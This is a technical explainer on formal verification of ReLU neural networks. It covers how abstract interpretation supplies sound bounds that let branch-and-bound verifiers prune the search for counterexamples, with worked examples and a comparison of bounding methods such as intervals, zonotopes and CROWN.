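# Abstract Interpretation as a Way to Prune the Search for Counterexamples in Neural Network Verification

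## What is being verified, and what tree has to be searched?

Neural network verification means proving mathematically how a trained network behaves on a whole set of inputs, including inputs that nobody has tested. Most of its methods come from program verification, the older study of proofs about ordinary software. One of these methods is abstract interpretation, which Patrick and Radhia Cousot formalised in the late 1970s. In abstract interpretation, an analyser runs a program on descriptions of sets of values instead of on single values. Neural network verifiers often combine it with a search for an input on which the network breaks a safety rule. Abstract interpretation shows that large parts of the search space contain no such input, so the verifier can skip them.

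### The question

A verification problem consists of a network $f$, a region $X$ of allowed inputs and a set $U$ of unsafe outputs. The question is whether any $x$ in $X$ has $f(x)$ in $U$. Such an input is a counterexample, and if none exists, the property holds. Singh, Laurel and colleagues (2025), in *Safety and Trust in Artificial Intelligence with Abstract Interpretation*, express the same question as an inclusion, asking whether the set of all outputs the network can produce from $X$ lies inside the set of safe outputs. Since $X$ usually contains infinitely many points, a verifier cannot run the network on each one.

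Verification checks specific properties of a network rather than its overall correctness. Albarghouthi (2021) explains in *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* that nobody can write down a mathematical definition of a picture of a cat, so there is no definition against which to prove a cat recogniser correct. People can still write down particular things that the network should or should not do.

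The most studied property is robustness. For a grey-scale image of 784 pixels that a network labels correctly, $X$ is the box of all images in which every pixel differs from the original by at most some small $\delta$. The unsafe outputs are those in which another label scores at least as high as the correct one. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) calls a network $\delta$-locally robust at a point if it assigns the same label throughout such a box around that point. Because the property is local, a proof for one image does not show that the network is robust at another.

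Their main case study concerned aircraft. ACAS Xu is a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft, and an early prototype of it used 45 small networks. Each network takes five numbers describing an encounter with an intruding aircraft (its distance, two angles and the two speeds) and gives a score to each of five advisories, of which the lowest-scoring one wins. One rule covers an intruder that is directly ahead and closing, in which case "clear of conflict" must not win. Here $X$ consists of the encounters with

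- a distance between 1,500 and 1,800 feet,
- a bearing within 0.06 radians of straight ahead,
- a relative heading of at least 3.10 radians, which is almost head-on,
- speeds of at least 980 feet per second for the aircraft itself and 960 for the intruder.

$U$ is the set of outputs in which "clear of conflict" has the lowest of the five scores. Katz and colleagues proved that the rule holds for all 42 networks they checked. Unlike the robustness property, this rule covers a whole class of situations and does not depend on any sample input.

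### A network as a program full of branches

The networks considered here alternate between an affine step and an activation step. The affine step computes weighted sums of the current values and adds constants. The activation step then applies the ReLU (rectified linear unit) function, $\max(0, z)$, to each result separately. When its input is negative, a ReLU is "off" and outputs 0. Otherwise, it is "on" and outputs its input unchanged.

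Gopinath, Wang and colleagues (2018), in *Symbolic Execution for Deep Neural Networks*, observed that a ReLU is therefore an if-else statement, although a network as usually written has no branches at all. Schlüter and Nolte (2022), in *Introduction to Symbolic Execution of Neural Networks*, carry the translation through for a network with two inputs, $a$ and $b$, and seven ReLUs. In slightly different notation, the program is:

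```
h1 = a + 2b;  h2 = a - 2b;  h3 = -a - 2b;  h4 = -a + 2b
if h1 < 0: h1 = 0
if h2 < 0: h2 = 0
if h3 < 0: h3 = 0
if h4 < 0: h4 = 0
k1 = h1 + h2 + h3 + h4 - 2;  k2 = h1 - 6;  k3 = h4 - 6
if k1 < 0: k1 = 0
if k2 < 0: k2 = 0
if k3 < 0: k3 = 0
return -k1 + 3*k2 + 3*k3
```

There are no loops, and every condition compares a weighted sum with zero.

Symbolic execution runs such a program with symbols in place of numbers. When it reaches an if statement, it follows both branches and records the condition for taking each one. The conditions collected so far along a path are its path condition. If no input can satisfy them all, the path is infeasible and the execution drops it. The paths form the symbolic execution tree, whose root is the start of the program and whose leaves are the ends of complete paths.

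Consider the path on which `h1` and `h2` are both on. Its path condition begins with $a + 2b \ge 0$ and $a - 2b \ge 0$. The next two ReLUs receive the negatives of these same expressions, so neither can output anything but 0, and there is no real choice to make. In the second layer `k1` becomes $2a - 2$ and `k2` becomes $a + 2b - 6$, while `k3` is $-6$ and therefore off. If `k1` and `k2` are on, the output is

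$$-(2a-2) + 3(a+2b-6) = a + 6b - 16.$$

The complete path condition reduces to two inequalities, $a \ge 2b$ and $a + 2b \ge 6$, which imply the others. They define a wedge in the input plane, and the network is affine inside it.

On every path of every ReLU network, the output is an affine function of the input, because composing affine functions gives another affine function. Schlüter and Nolte can therefore store the whole symbolic state as one matrix and one vector, however deep the network is, whereas the expressions in symbolic execution of ordinary software can become arbitrarily complex. This makes a single path of a ReLU network easy to verify. The path condition is a list of linear inequalities and the output is affine, so if $X$ and $U$ are also described by linear inequalities, the search for a counterexample on that path is a linear program, which computers can solve in polynomial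 time. Suppose that both inputs lie between 0 and 4 and that any output above 1 is unsafe. On the path above, the largest possible output is 0, at $a = 4$ and $b = 2$, so this path contains no counterexample.

The tree can have too many paths to search. An activation pattern records which ReLUs are on and which are off, and $n$ ReLUs allow up to $2^n$ patterns. The seven-ReLU network has up to 128, though Schlüter and Nolte's tree has only 13 leaves after infeasible paths are removed. An ACAS Xu network has 300 ReLUs, and $2^{300}$ is about $2 \times 10^{90}$. Excluding infeasible paths reduces the count, and a small input region reduces it further, but Schlüter and Nolte report that both theory and experiment still suggest exponential growth. They judge a complete tree too large to compute for most networks of practical interest.

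### Why no shortcut works for every network

There is probably no fast algorithm that avoids the tree in every case. Katz and colleagues argued in 2017 that the verification problem is NP-complete, and Sälzer and Lange (2022), in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*, found and repaired gaps in the proof. A computer can quickly check a proposed solution to an NP-complete problem, but nobody knows how to find one quickly in every case, and most computer scientists believe that it cannot be done.

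Sälzer and Lange repair the original argument by guessing the activation pattern and then solving the linear program that belongs to it. The original argument guessed and checked the counterexample itself, without showing that some counterexample has a reasonably short description; a real number can need endlessly many digits. The difficulty therefore lies in choosing on or off for each ReLU rather than in the numerical values of the inputs. If the number of ReLUs stays below a fixed bound, the problem can be solved in polynomial time. A network with no ReLUs is affine, so one linear program is enough to answer each question. *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* (2026) cites this fact in a wider study of which features of a network make such questions hard.

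The other half of the proof shows that a network can encode logical puzzles. For inputs that are 0 or 1, the expression $1 - \max(0,\, 1 - x_1 - x_2 - x_3)$ equals 1 exactly when at least one input is 1, so a network can compute a logical "or". Sälzer and Lange show that the problem remains hard even with a single hidden layer and a single output. *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (2025) adds that brute-force enumeration is essentially optimal in how its running time depends on the number of inputs.

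These results describe the worst case. Unless P = NP, any verifier that always reaches the right answer will take more than polynomial time on some networks, though a given network may not be one of them. A counterexample is enough to show that a network is unsafe, and anyone can check it by running the network once. No equally short proof of safety is known in general, and the obvious proof goes through every path. A method that rules out many paths with one calculation is therefore most valuable for proving safety.

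### Running the network on sets

Abstract interpretation supplies such calculations. It starts from a concrete set, the values that some quantities in the program can take together, and replaces it with an abstract element. An abstract element is a compact description from a fixed family of shapes, called the abstract domain. The simplest domain is intervals, which keep a lower and an upper bound for each quantity. The concretisation of an abstract element $D$, written $\gamma(D)$, is the set of all concrete values that fit the description. It must contain the original set and may contain more, in which case it is an over-approximation.

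Each operation in the program then needs a counterpart that works on descriptions. If $F$ is the true effect of an operation on sets and $T$ is its abstract counterpart, the requirement is

$$F(\gamma(D)) \subseteq \gamma(T(D)).$$

The new description must cover everything the operation can produce. If each step meets this requirement, so does the whole sequence, and therefore the description at the end of the network covers every output that an input in $X$ can produce.

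Singh and colleagues work through a network with two inputs, $x_1$ between 0 and 0.6 and $x_2$ between 0.1 and 0.7. Its hidden layer computes $p = \max(0, x_1 + x_2)$ and $q = \max(0, x_1 - x_2)$, and its two output scores are $s = p + q + 0.5$ and $t = 2p - q - 1$. The property is that $s$ always exceeds $t$. With intervals:

- $x_1 + x_2$ lies in $[0.1, 1.3]$, so the first ReLU is always on and $p$ lies in $[0.1, 1.3]$.
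- $x_1 - x_2$ lies in $[-0.7, 0.5]$, so the second ReLU may be on or off and $q$ lies in $[0, 0.5]$.
- $s$ lies in $[0.6, 2.3]$ and $t$ in $[-1.3, 1.6]$.

The first line shows that the first ReLU is always on, so the verifier never needs to branch on it. The second ReLU is an unstable neuron, one that the current bounds cannot show to be always on or always off. The calculation is inconclusive at the output because the intervals for $s$ and $t$ overlap. They allow $s$ to be 0.6 while $t$ is 1.6.

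In fact it could not, and a smaller example shows what went wrong. If $x$ lies anywhere in $[0, 1]$, then $x - x$ is always 0. Interval arithmetic returns $[-1, 1]$, because it subtracts the largest possible value from the smallest and the smallest from the largest, without tracking that both operands are the same number. The scores $s$ and $t$ likewise share $p$ and $q$, but their intervals don't record this. Subtracting the formulas before inserting any bounds gives $s - t = 1.5 - p + 2q$, which is at least $1.5 - 1.3 = 0.2$, so the property holds. The apparent violation was spurious, meaning that it existed only in the over-approximation. Singh and colleagues prove the same property with zonotopes, a domain that tracks shared quantities but requires more computation per step.

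### Branch and bound

Branch and bound combines a fast calculation that sometimes proves safety but is otherwise inconclusive with an exhaustive search that always gives an answer but may take too long to be practical. The verifier first computes an over-approximation of the network's outputs for the original problem. If that contains no unsafe output, the network is safe. If it does contain one, the verifier may test a suspicious input on the real network to see whether it is a true counterexample. If no counterexample is found, the verifier splits the problem into two subproblems and treats each in the same way. When a subproblem's over-approximation avoids the unsafe set, the verifier prunes it, which means discarding it along with all the subproblems it would have split into.

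Pruning saves more work the earlier it happens. In a network with 300 ReLUs, a subproblem with 20 of them fixed still covers up to $2^{280}$ activation patterns, and one successful bound removes them all from the search. The next section proves that this is valid and includes a worked example.

Schlüter and Nolte describe abstract interpretation in this role as a "bounding heuristic". The term is accurate about running time but misleading about the verdict, because pruning with a sound bound never discards a real counterexample. A chess program that drops unpromising moves by a rule of thumb, by contrast, may drop the winning one. A sound bound covers every output of the subproblem, so if the subproblem contains a real counterexample, the over-approximation touches the unsafe set and the verifier keeps the subproblem. However, the bound may be too loose to discard anything. In the worst case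 every bound is too loose, the verifier splits down to single activation patterns, and computing the bounds only adds to the time enumeration takes.

A verifier is sound if it never declares an unsafe network safe, and complete if, given enough time, it always ends with a proof or a real counterexample. Abstract interpretation by itself is sound but incomplete, and the interval version has to answer "unknown" on the example above. Branch and bound can make it complete, provided that an exact method checks the leaves of the tree. Intervals are not exact even at the leaves, because they don't record when two values depend on the same quantity, which can loosen the bounds even without a ReLU. But since every ReLU is fixed at a leaf, a linear program can decide exactly whether the leaf contains a counterexample.

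That last argument assumes that the verifier splits on ReLUs, with a chosen ReLU on in one subproblem and off in the other. Each split then corresponds to one if statement in the program, and the search follows the symbolic execution tree, with the fixed ReLUs serving as the path condition. The verifier may take the if statements out of program order, in which case a subproblem covers all the paths consistent with the ReLUs fixed so far. After at most $n$ splits along any branch, no ReLUs are left to split on.

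A verifier can also split the input region into smaller boxes, for instance by halving the range of one input. This search does not follow the execution tree, because one path through the program can appear in many boxes, and a small box may still contain inputs that take different paths. Smaller boxes give tighter bounds and tend to leave fewer ReLUs unstable, but no fixed number of splits guarantees that the search will end. If the worst output lies exactly on the edge of the unsafe set, halving may go on forever. The number of boxes can also grow exponentially with the number of inputs. Halving every input range once produces 32 boxes for an ACAS Xu problem, which has five inputs, and $2^{784}$ for an image of 784 pixels, far more than the number of activation patterns in a 300-ReLU network.

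## How can one calculation show that a whole subtree is safe?

Each node of the search tree represents the set of inputs in $X$ that satisfy its path condition. Each split adds an inequality, so a child's set is always a subset of its parent's. Anything true of all inputs at a node is therefore also true of all inputs at the nodes below it.

### The pruning rule

Let $S$ be the set of inputs at a node, and let $A$ be the abstract element that the analysis computes for the network's output on $S$. If $\gamma(A)$ contains no unsafe output, then no path through the node contains a counterexample, so the search can prune the subtree.

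To prove this, suppose an input $x$ follows some path through the node. The path's condition includes all of the node's inequalities, so $x$ is in $S$. The analysis is sound, so $f(x)$ is in $\gamma(A)$. Since $\gamma(A)$ and $U$ are disjoint, $f(x)$ is safe. This argument holds for any number of paths through the node, even $2^{280}$.

The proof relies on the inclusion $f(S) \subseteq \gamma(A)$, which holds as long as every abstract step covers whatever the real operation can produce. When the verifier has fixed a ReLU, the analysis replaces it with the constant 0 or the identity function. The inclusion still holds because it only concerns inputs in $S$, where the replacement agrees with the ReLU.

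The analysis can also use the node's inequalities to remove values from its description, which Singh and colleagues call intersecting an abstract element with a linear constraint. This step may leave in values that cannot occur, but it must not remove any that can. Ignoring the inequalities is also sound, though it gives a looser bound. For the same reason, a parent's bound is valid for its children, so a verifier can keep whichever is tighter, the parent's bound or the child's own.

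### A search with two ReLUs

Consider a network whose inputs $x_1$ and $x_2$ both lie in $[-1, 1]$:

$$a = x_1 + x_2, \qquad b = x_1 - x_2, \qquad y = \mathrm{ReLU}(a) + \mathrm{ReLU}(b).$$

Any $y$ above 2.5 is unsafe. The true maximum of $y$ is 2, because $y$ equals $2x_1$ when both ReLUs are on, $x_1 + x_2$ or $x_1 - x_2$ when one is on, and 0 when neither is, so the network is safe. Its full tree has seven nodes: the root, two children for $a$, and four leaves.

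At the root, $a$ and $b$ both range over $[-2, 2]$. Intervals bound each ReLU by 2 and therefore $y$ by 4. Linear bounds do better by keeping a formula in the inputs instead of a single number. Between $-2$ and 2, the graph of a ReLU never rises above the straight line that joins its endpoints, so $\mathrm{ReLU}(a) \le a/2 + 1$, and likewise for $b$. Adding the two gives

$$y \le \frac{a + b}{2} + 2 = x_1 + 2 \le 3.$$

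The $x_2$ terms cancel, which cannot happen with intervals. But 3 is still above 2.5, so the verifier splits on $a$.

In the child with $a \le 0$, the first ReLU outputs 0 and $y = \mathrm{ReLU}(b) \le 2$. The verifier prunes this child without checking its two leaves.

In the child with $a \ge 0$, the first ReLU outputs $a$ itself, and

$$y \le a + \frac{b}{2} + 1 = \frac{3x_1 + x_2}{2} + 1 \le 3.$$

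The split has not helped here. The bound reaches 3 at the input $(1, 1)$, where $a = 2$ and $b = 0$. At that point the straight line for $b$ gives 1 although the true value is 0, while the line for $a$ was already exact before the split. Lu and Kumar (2019) explain in *Neural Network Branching for Neural Network Verification* that a split removes the relaxation of the ReLU it fixes, because the graph is a straight line on each side of zero. The other relaxations stay in place unless their bounds also tighten. The error at $(1, 1)$ came from $b$, so the verifier has to split on $b$.

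| Node | Interval bound on $y$ | Linear bound on $y$ | Action with linear bounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| root | 4 | 3 | split on $a$ |
| $a \le 0$ | 2 | 2 | prune |
| $a \ge 0$ | 4 | 3 | split on $b$ |
| $a \ge 0,\ b \le 0$ | 2 | 2 | prune |
| $a \ge 0,\ b \ge 0$ | 4 | 2 | prune |

The search visits five of the seven nodes. In the last row, both ReLUs are on and $y = a + b = 2x_1$, which is at most 2. Interval arithmetic adds the upper bounds of $a$ and $b$ separately and gets 4, so a verifier that used only intervals would be stuck at this leaf, with no ReLU left to split.

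Whether the root can be pruned also depends on the threshold. If only outputs above 3.5 were unsafe, the linear bound of 3 would prune the root and end the search. If outputs above 1.5 were unsafe, the network would violate the property, but an upper bound can't prove a violation, so the verifier would have to find an actual unsafe input. Ferrari, Müller and colleagues (2022), in *Complete Verification via Multi-Neuron Relaxation Guided Branch-and-Bound*, look for one by running the network on the input where the bound is highest. Here the root bound $x_1 + 2$ is highest wherever $x_1 = 1$, for example at $(1, 1)$. The network outputs 2 there, so $(1, 1)$ is a counterexample for the threshold of 1.5. For the threshold of 2.5, the same test finds no counterexample and the search continues.

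### Infeasible paths and stable neurons

A safe output bound is one of three ways bounds shrink the tree. The other two appear in the same network if $x_1$ is restricted to $[0.5, 1]$. Both ReLUs are still unstable, since $a$ and $b$ now range over $[-0.5, 2]$, but they cannot both be off. That would require $a + b \le 0$, and $a + b = 2x_1$ is at least 1. The path condition for "both off" is infeasible, so the verifier can discard that leaf whatever its output bound is. A linear program with the node's inequalities as constraints detects the infeasibility.

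The verifier can also use the fact one step earlier. Once it has fixed $a \le 0$, it can work out that $b = 2x_1 - a \ge 1$. The second ReLU is then stable (always on) and needs no split. Ehlers (2017), in *Formal Verification of Piece-Wise Linear Feed-Forward Neural Networks*, built this kind of inference into a verifier called Planet, which derives the states of further ReLUs from those already fixed. He compares it to unit propagation, the step in which a solver for logical formulas sets every variable whose value follows from earlier choices. Each ReLU settled this way halves the number of activation patterns left to consider below the node.

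Planet also records conflicts. After finding that $a$ and $b$ cannot both be off, a verifier can reject that combination wherever it comes up again. It comes up only once in this small tree, but in a larger network it can recur under thousands of settings of the other ReLUs.

### The complete procedure

With these pieces, the search runs as follows.

1. Put the original problem, with no ReLU fixed, on a list.
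2. If the list is empty, stop and report that the property is proved. If time has run out, stop and report a timeout.
3. Take a subproblem from the list. If a feasibility check shows that no input satisfies its path condition, discard it and return to step 2.
4. Compute bounds on the ReLU inputs and on the output. If the output bound contains nothing unsafe, discard the subproblem and return to step 2. Otherwise, note which ReLUs the bounds have shown to be stable.
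5. Run the real network on a promising input from $X$. If the output is unsafe, stop and report the counterexample.
6. If any ReLU is still unstable, choose one, put both the "on" and the "off" subproblem on the list, and return to step 2.
7. If none is unstable, the network is affine on this subproblem. Solve it exactly with a linear program. Report a counterexample if there is one. Otherwise, discard the subproblem and return to step 2.

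The input in step 5 does not have to satisfy the subproblem's path condition, because any allowed input with an unsafe output is a counterexample to the original property.

A "proved" answer is correct because the two halves of a split together contain every input of their parent, and the verifier discards a subproblem only after showing that it contains no counterexample. When the list is empty, every input in $X$ belongs to some discarded subproblem, so none of them is a counterexample. The halves overlap where the ReLU's input is exactly 0, but this at worst duplicates a little work.

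The procedure is also complete. No branch has more than $n$ splits, so the tree has at most $2^{n+1} - 1$ nodes, and the search eventually either finds a counterexample or empties the list. This holds however loose the bounds in step 4 are.

It does depend on step 7. Suppose the version with $x_1 \ge 0.5$ now outputs $2 - y$, and any output above 1.5 is unsafe. The true maximum is 1, since $y$ is never below 1 in this region. Suppose also that the search reaches the leaf where both ReLUs are off, and the verifier has not checked feasibility. It sets both ReLUs to 0 and calculates an output of 2. This looks unsafe, but no ReLU is left to split, and the verifier will never find a counterexample because no input reaches the leaf. *Fast and Complete* (2020) proves that branch and bound with fast linear bounds is incomplete without feasibility checks, even when the verifier has split every ReLU.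 It also proves that the method becomes complete if linear programming detects all infeasible leaves. Solving linear programs is slower than computing the bounds, but they are needed only at the bottom of the tree.

### Verification as minimisation

The first tools for verifying ReLU networks came from several communities with different vocabularies, and it was hard to tell what made one faster than another. *A Unified View of Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* (Bunel, Turkaslan and colleagues, 2017) showed that several of them were versions of one branch-and-bound algorithm.

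Verifiers first turn the property into a single number. In the example this is the safety margin $2.5 - y$, which an extra affine layer at the end of the network can compute. The property holds if the smallest possible margin is not negative. Properties with several clauses can also be turned into one number. For instance, the ACAS Xu rule that "clear of conflict" must not be the chosen advisory requires some other advisory to have a lower score, which is true when the largest of four score differences is positive. A network can compute this maximum with additional ReLUs, because $\max(u, v) = \mathrm{ReLU}(u - v) + v$.

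Verification is then a minimisation problem. The general algorithm keeps the smallest margin found so far at a real input and drops every subproblem whose lower bound rules out a smaller one. It has found the minimum when the lowest remaining bound almost equals that margin. But a verifier needs only the sign of the minimum, so it can start with 0 in place of the smallest margin found. It then prunes every subproblem with a positive lower bound and stops as soon as it finds a negative margin at a real input. In the example with the threshold of 3.5, the sign is clear at the root, whereas finding the exact minimum takes five nodes.

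To turn this outline into a tool, a designer has to choose

- which subproblem to take from the list next,
- how to split it,
- how to compute its bounds, both from below and by trying real inputs.

The extended account, *Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* (Bunel, Lu and colleagues, 2019), describes four earlier verifiers in these terms. Reluplex, Planet and Neurify split on ReLUs, while ReluVal splits the input region. Reluplex and Planet use different relaxations. Reluplex bounds an unstable ReLU from above only by the largest value the ReLU can take, which gives $y \le 4$ at the root of the two-ReLU example. Planet uses the straight line as the upper bound and gets $y \le 3$. With the threshold at 3.5, Planet could therefore finish at the root, but Reluplex would have to split.

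Once the parts are separate, they can be recombined, and Bunel and colleagues reported that their new combinations were almost a hundred times faster than the best earlier verifiers. Calling Reluplex and Planet special cases of the generic algorithm describes their splitting and bounding, but not how they learn from conflicts, because the generic algorithm has no step for that.

### Cutting the input region instead

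The same algorithm works if the verifier splits the box of inputs. Suppose that it cuts the two-ReLU example at $x_2 = 0$. In the upper half, $a$ ranges over $[-1, 2]$ and $b$ over $[-2, 1]$, so the straight lines become $\mathrm{ReLU}(a) \le \tfrac{2}{3}(a + 1)$ and $\mathrm{ReLU}(b) \le \tfrac{1}{3}(b + 2)$. Their sum is

$$y \le x_1 + \frac{x_2}{3} + \frac{4}{3} \le \frac{8}{3}.$$

By symmetry, the lower half has the same bound, $8/3$. This is lower than the root's bound of 3, but at about 2.67 it is still too high for the verifier to prune either half. The verifier has to cut both again, at $x_1 = 0$. Two of the resulting quarters have a bound of 1, and the other two have a bound of exactly 2.5, which is just low enough to prune. The search uses seven boxes in total, compared with five nodes for the search on ReLUs. If the verifier had cut at $x_1 = 0$ first, it would have pruned the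 left half immediately, with a bound of $4/3$, and needed only five boxes.

If the threshold is lowered to 2, the property still holds. The search on ReLUs visits the same five nodes as before, since its three pruned nodes all have a bound of 2. But the search on inputs never ends with these bounds. However small the boxes become, one of them has its corner at $(1, 1)$. On a square box of side $h$ at that corner, the first ReLU is stable and the second is not, and the linear bound is $2 + h/2$. This is above 2 for every $h > 0$, so the box is never pruned.

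One advantage of input splits, as Bunel and colleagues point out, is that they cannot create an infeasible subproblem, because half of a box always contains some inputs. A smaller box also makes it easy to tighten the bounds in every layer, whereas fixing a ReLU may not tighten the bounds in the layers before it.

### Both kinds of split in one tool

PyRAT, a verifier that the French research organisation CEA has developed since 2019, offers both. *Neural Network Verification with PyRAT* (Lemesle, Lehmann and Le Gall, 2025) presents the two algorithms side by side, and they are nearly the same.

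When PyRAT splits on inputs, it keeps a list of boxes. It takes one, propagates it through the network with an abstract domain, and drops it if the property holds there. If the result is unclear, PyRAT cuts the box into equal parts along one input and adds the parts to the list. It chooses that input by multiplying each input's estimated influence on the property by its current width.

For ReLU splits, the input box stays the same and the list contains sets of ReLUs, each fixed as positive or negative. PyRAT passes these signs to the analysis as extra constraints, which its constrained zonotopes (zonotopes with linear inequalities attached) can store directly. If the result is unclear, PyRAT picks an unstable ReLU and makes two copies of the set, one with that ReLU fixed as positive and one with it fixed as negative.

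Before the analysis starts, PyRAT looks for counterexamples by trying random inputs and adversarial attacks, which are searches designed to make a network fail. It can also apply the pruning rule in reverse. If everything in the over-approximation of a box's outputs is unsafe, then every input in the box is a counterexample. In the two-ReLU example with the threshold of 1.5, the box where both inputs lie between 0.9 and 1 has outputs of at least 1.8, so every point in it is a counterexample. For a ReLU split, this reasoning also requires proof that the subproblem contains at least one input.

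PyRAT can return "True", "False", "Timeout" or "Unknown", where "Unknown" means that the chosen analysis was too imprecise to decide. Lemesle and colleagues state that with ReLU splits and unlimited time, PyRAT always reaches "True" or "False" because its domains represent linear functions exactly. This cannot apply to its interval domain, as the leaf with an interval bound of 4 shows. The guarantee requires a domain that keeps the dependence on the inputs and takes the path condition into account. PyRAT must also round its bounds outward for the proof to hold despite rounding errors in computer arithmetic, and it can do this only on a CPU, not a GPU.

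The better kind of split depends largely on the number of inputs. Using constrained zonotopes on 186 ACAS Xu problems, which have five inputs each, PyRAT proved 138 properties with input splits and 83 with ReLU splits. On 100 robustness problems for colour images of 32 by 32 pixels, it proved 8 without splitting, 8 with input splits, and 32 with ReLU splits.

A smaller test shows how much of a tree pruning can remove. Its network detects failures in the mooring lines of offshore platforms and has three hidden layers of 25 neurons, which allows up to $2^{75}$ activation patterns, or about $4 \times 10^{22}$. Depending on the property, between 60% and 100% of the ReLUs were unstable at the start, and a single analysis was not enough to prove any of the four properties. With ReLU splits and constrained zonotopes, PyRAT proved all four, and the hardest took 1,067 analyses. The same property took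 10,113 analyses with input splits and ordinary zonotopes. Yet the total time for the four properties was about 95 seconds either way, because an analysis averaged about 0.006 seconds with ordinary zonotopes and about 0.03 seconds with constrained ones.

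## Which bounds are tight enough to prune, and what do they cost?

Bounding methods differ in how they handle an unstable ReLU, whose input $z$ has a range $[l, u]$ with $l < 0 < u$. They also differ in how well they track values that depend on the same quantity.

The table lists the main methods, roughly from loosest to tightest. In it, $\lambda = u/(u-l)$ is the slope of the line joining the two ends of the ReLU's graph. The last column shows the result of applying each method, before any split, to the two-ReLU network from the previous section, $y = \mathrm{ReLU}(a) + \mathrm{ReLU}(b)$ with $a = x_1 + x_2$ and $b = x_1 - x_2$. The true maximum of $y$ is 2, and outputs above 2.5 are unsafe.

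| Method | What replaces an unstable ReLU | Upper bound on $y$ |
|---|---|---|
| Intervals | any value from $0$ to $u$ | 4 |
| Symbolic intervals | an upper formula $\lambda(z-l)$ and a lower one, both in the network's inputs | 3 |
| Zonotopes | the band between $\lambda z$ and $\lambda(z-l)$ | 3 |
| DeepPoly, CROWN | the region between $\alpha z$ and $\lambda(z-l)$, with $\alpha$ set by a rule | 3 |
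| α-CROWN | the same region, with $\alpha$ optimised | 3 |
| Linear program | all values that are at least $0$, at least $z$ and at most $\lambda(z-l)$ | 3 |
| Joint relaxation | the same, plus inequalities that link several ReLUs | 2 |
| Cutting planes | the same, plus inequalities between any parts of the network | 2 |

Only the last two methods prune the root. The five that give 3 still differ in their lower bounds and in deeper networks.

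### Intervals, formulas and zonotopes

Intervals need a single pass through the network with two numbers per neuron, which takes about as much computation as running the network twice. Symbolic methods track some shared quantities by storing formulas. In *Analyzing Deep Neural Networks with Symbolic Propagation*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2019) keep the formula unchanged through a ReLU that is always on and represent the output of an unstable ReLU with a new symbol whose range is $[0, u]$. This is enough to prune the leaf where both ReLUs are on, which plain intervals could not prune. At the root, both ReLUs are unstable, and the method does no better than intervals.

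Later versions also carry formulas through unstable ReLUs. *Dynamic Back-Substitution in Bound-Propagation-Based Neural Network Verification* (Kouvaros, Brückner et al., 2025) describes the forward version. Every neuron has an upper and a lower formula in terms of the network's inputs, and an unstable ReLU turns its upper formula $F$ into $\lambda(F - l)$. In the example, this gives $x_1 + 2$, so the bound is 3. Each formula needs one coefficient per input, so with $n$ inputs the method takes roughly $n$ times as much computation as intervals.

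A zonotope writes each value as a centre plus multiples of shared noise symbols $\varepsilon_1, \varepsilon_2, \ldots$, each of which lies between $-1$ and 1. Affine steps lose nothing, because they only add and scale these expressions. At an unstable ReLU, the analysis stores the middle of the band between the two parallel lines and adds a new symbol for the band's width:

$$\mathrm{ReLU}(z) = \lambda z + \mu + \mu\,\varepsilon_{\text{new}}, \qquad \mu = -\frac{\lambda l}{2}.$$

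Both ReLUs in the example have $\lambda = \mu = \tfrac12$, so $y = x_1 + 1 + \tfrac12(\varepsilon_3 + \varepsilon_4)$, which ranges from $-1$ to 3. The lower bound is loose because $y$ is never negative. The two lines bounding each ReLU have to be parallel, so the lower one is negative wherever $z$ is. Each unstable ReLU also adds a symbol, lengthening the expressions in every later layer.

General polyhedra, which allow any set of linear inequalities, would be more precise. But at each unstable ReLU the analysis has to merge the "on" and "off" cases into one polyhedron, and Yang and colleagues point out that this can take exponential time and memory. They consider general polyhedra impractical for large networks.

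### Working backwards from the output

DeepPoly and CROWN bound each unstable ReLU with one upper and one lower line. Any slope $\alpha$ from 0 to 1 gives a valid lower line, because $\alpha z$ never exceeds $\max(0, z)$. Both methods substitute backwards from the output, one layer at a time, until only the network's inputs remain. To get an upper bound, they replace each ReLU with its upper line if its coefficient is positive and with its lower line if its coefficient is negative.

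A deeper network shows what is gained. Kouvaros and colleagues extend the same two ReLUs with further layers. Write $A = \mathrm{ReLU}(a)$ and $B = \mathrm{ReLU}(b)$, and let $p = A + B$, $q = A - B$ and $r = \mathrm{ReLU}(p) + \mathrm{ReLU}(q)$. The true maximum of $r$ is 4. Intervals give 6, and forward formulas give 5. The backward method uses the facts that $p$ is never negative and $q$ lies in $[-2, 2]$:

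$$r \le p + \frac{q}{2} + 1 = \frac{3A}{2} + \frac{B}{2} + 1 \le x_1 + \frac{x_2}{2} + 3 \le 4.5.$$

The forward method uses an upper bound on $B$ to compute $p$ and a lower bound on $B$ to compute $q$, even though $B$ has the same value in both. The backward method first adds the two coefficients of $B$, $1$ and $-\tfrac12$, so it needs only one line to bound $B$.

The extra precision takes a lot of computation because every line depends on $l$ and $u$, and tight values for these require their own backward pass. Passing $m$ formulas back from layer $j$ takes on the order of $m(s_j s_{j-1} + \cdots + s_1 s_0)$ multiplications, where $s_k$ is the width of layer $k$. If all layers have the same width, the total for the whole network therefore grows with the square of the depth. *Clip-and-Verify* (Zhou, Chavez and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with hidden layers of 4,096, 2,048 and 100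 neurons, of which between 800 and 1,600 are unstable. Recomputing all the bounds for a single subproblem can take 10 seconds, while inserting new input ranges into the old formulas takes 0.3 seconds.

### Choosing the lower slopes

The upper bound of 3 uses only upper lines, so $\alpha$ plays no part in it. Suppose instead that the property to prove is $y \ge x_1$, which is true. With both slopes at 0, the bound is $y - x_1 \ge -x_1 \ge -1$. With both at 1, it is $y - x_1 \ge 2x_1 - x_1 = x_1 \ge -1$. DeepPoly's rule always picks 0 or 1, and no such choice proves the property. With both slopes at $\tfrac12$, however,

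$$y - x_1 \ge \frac{a}{2} + \frac{b}{2} - x_1 = 0.$$

α-CROWN searches for such slopes by gradient ascent, the procedure that trains neural networks run in the direction that raises the bound. Each step costs about as much as another pass of CROWN. The search can stop at any time, since every slope between 0 and 1 gives a valid bound.

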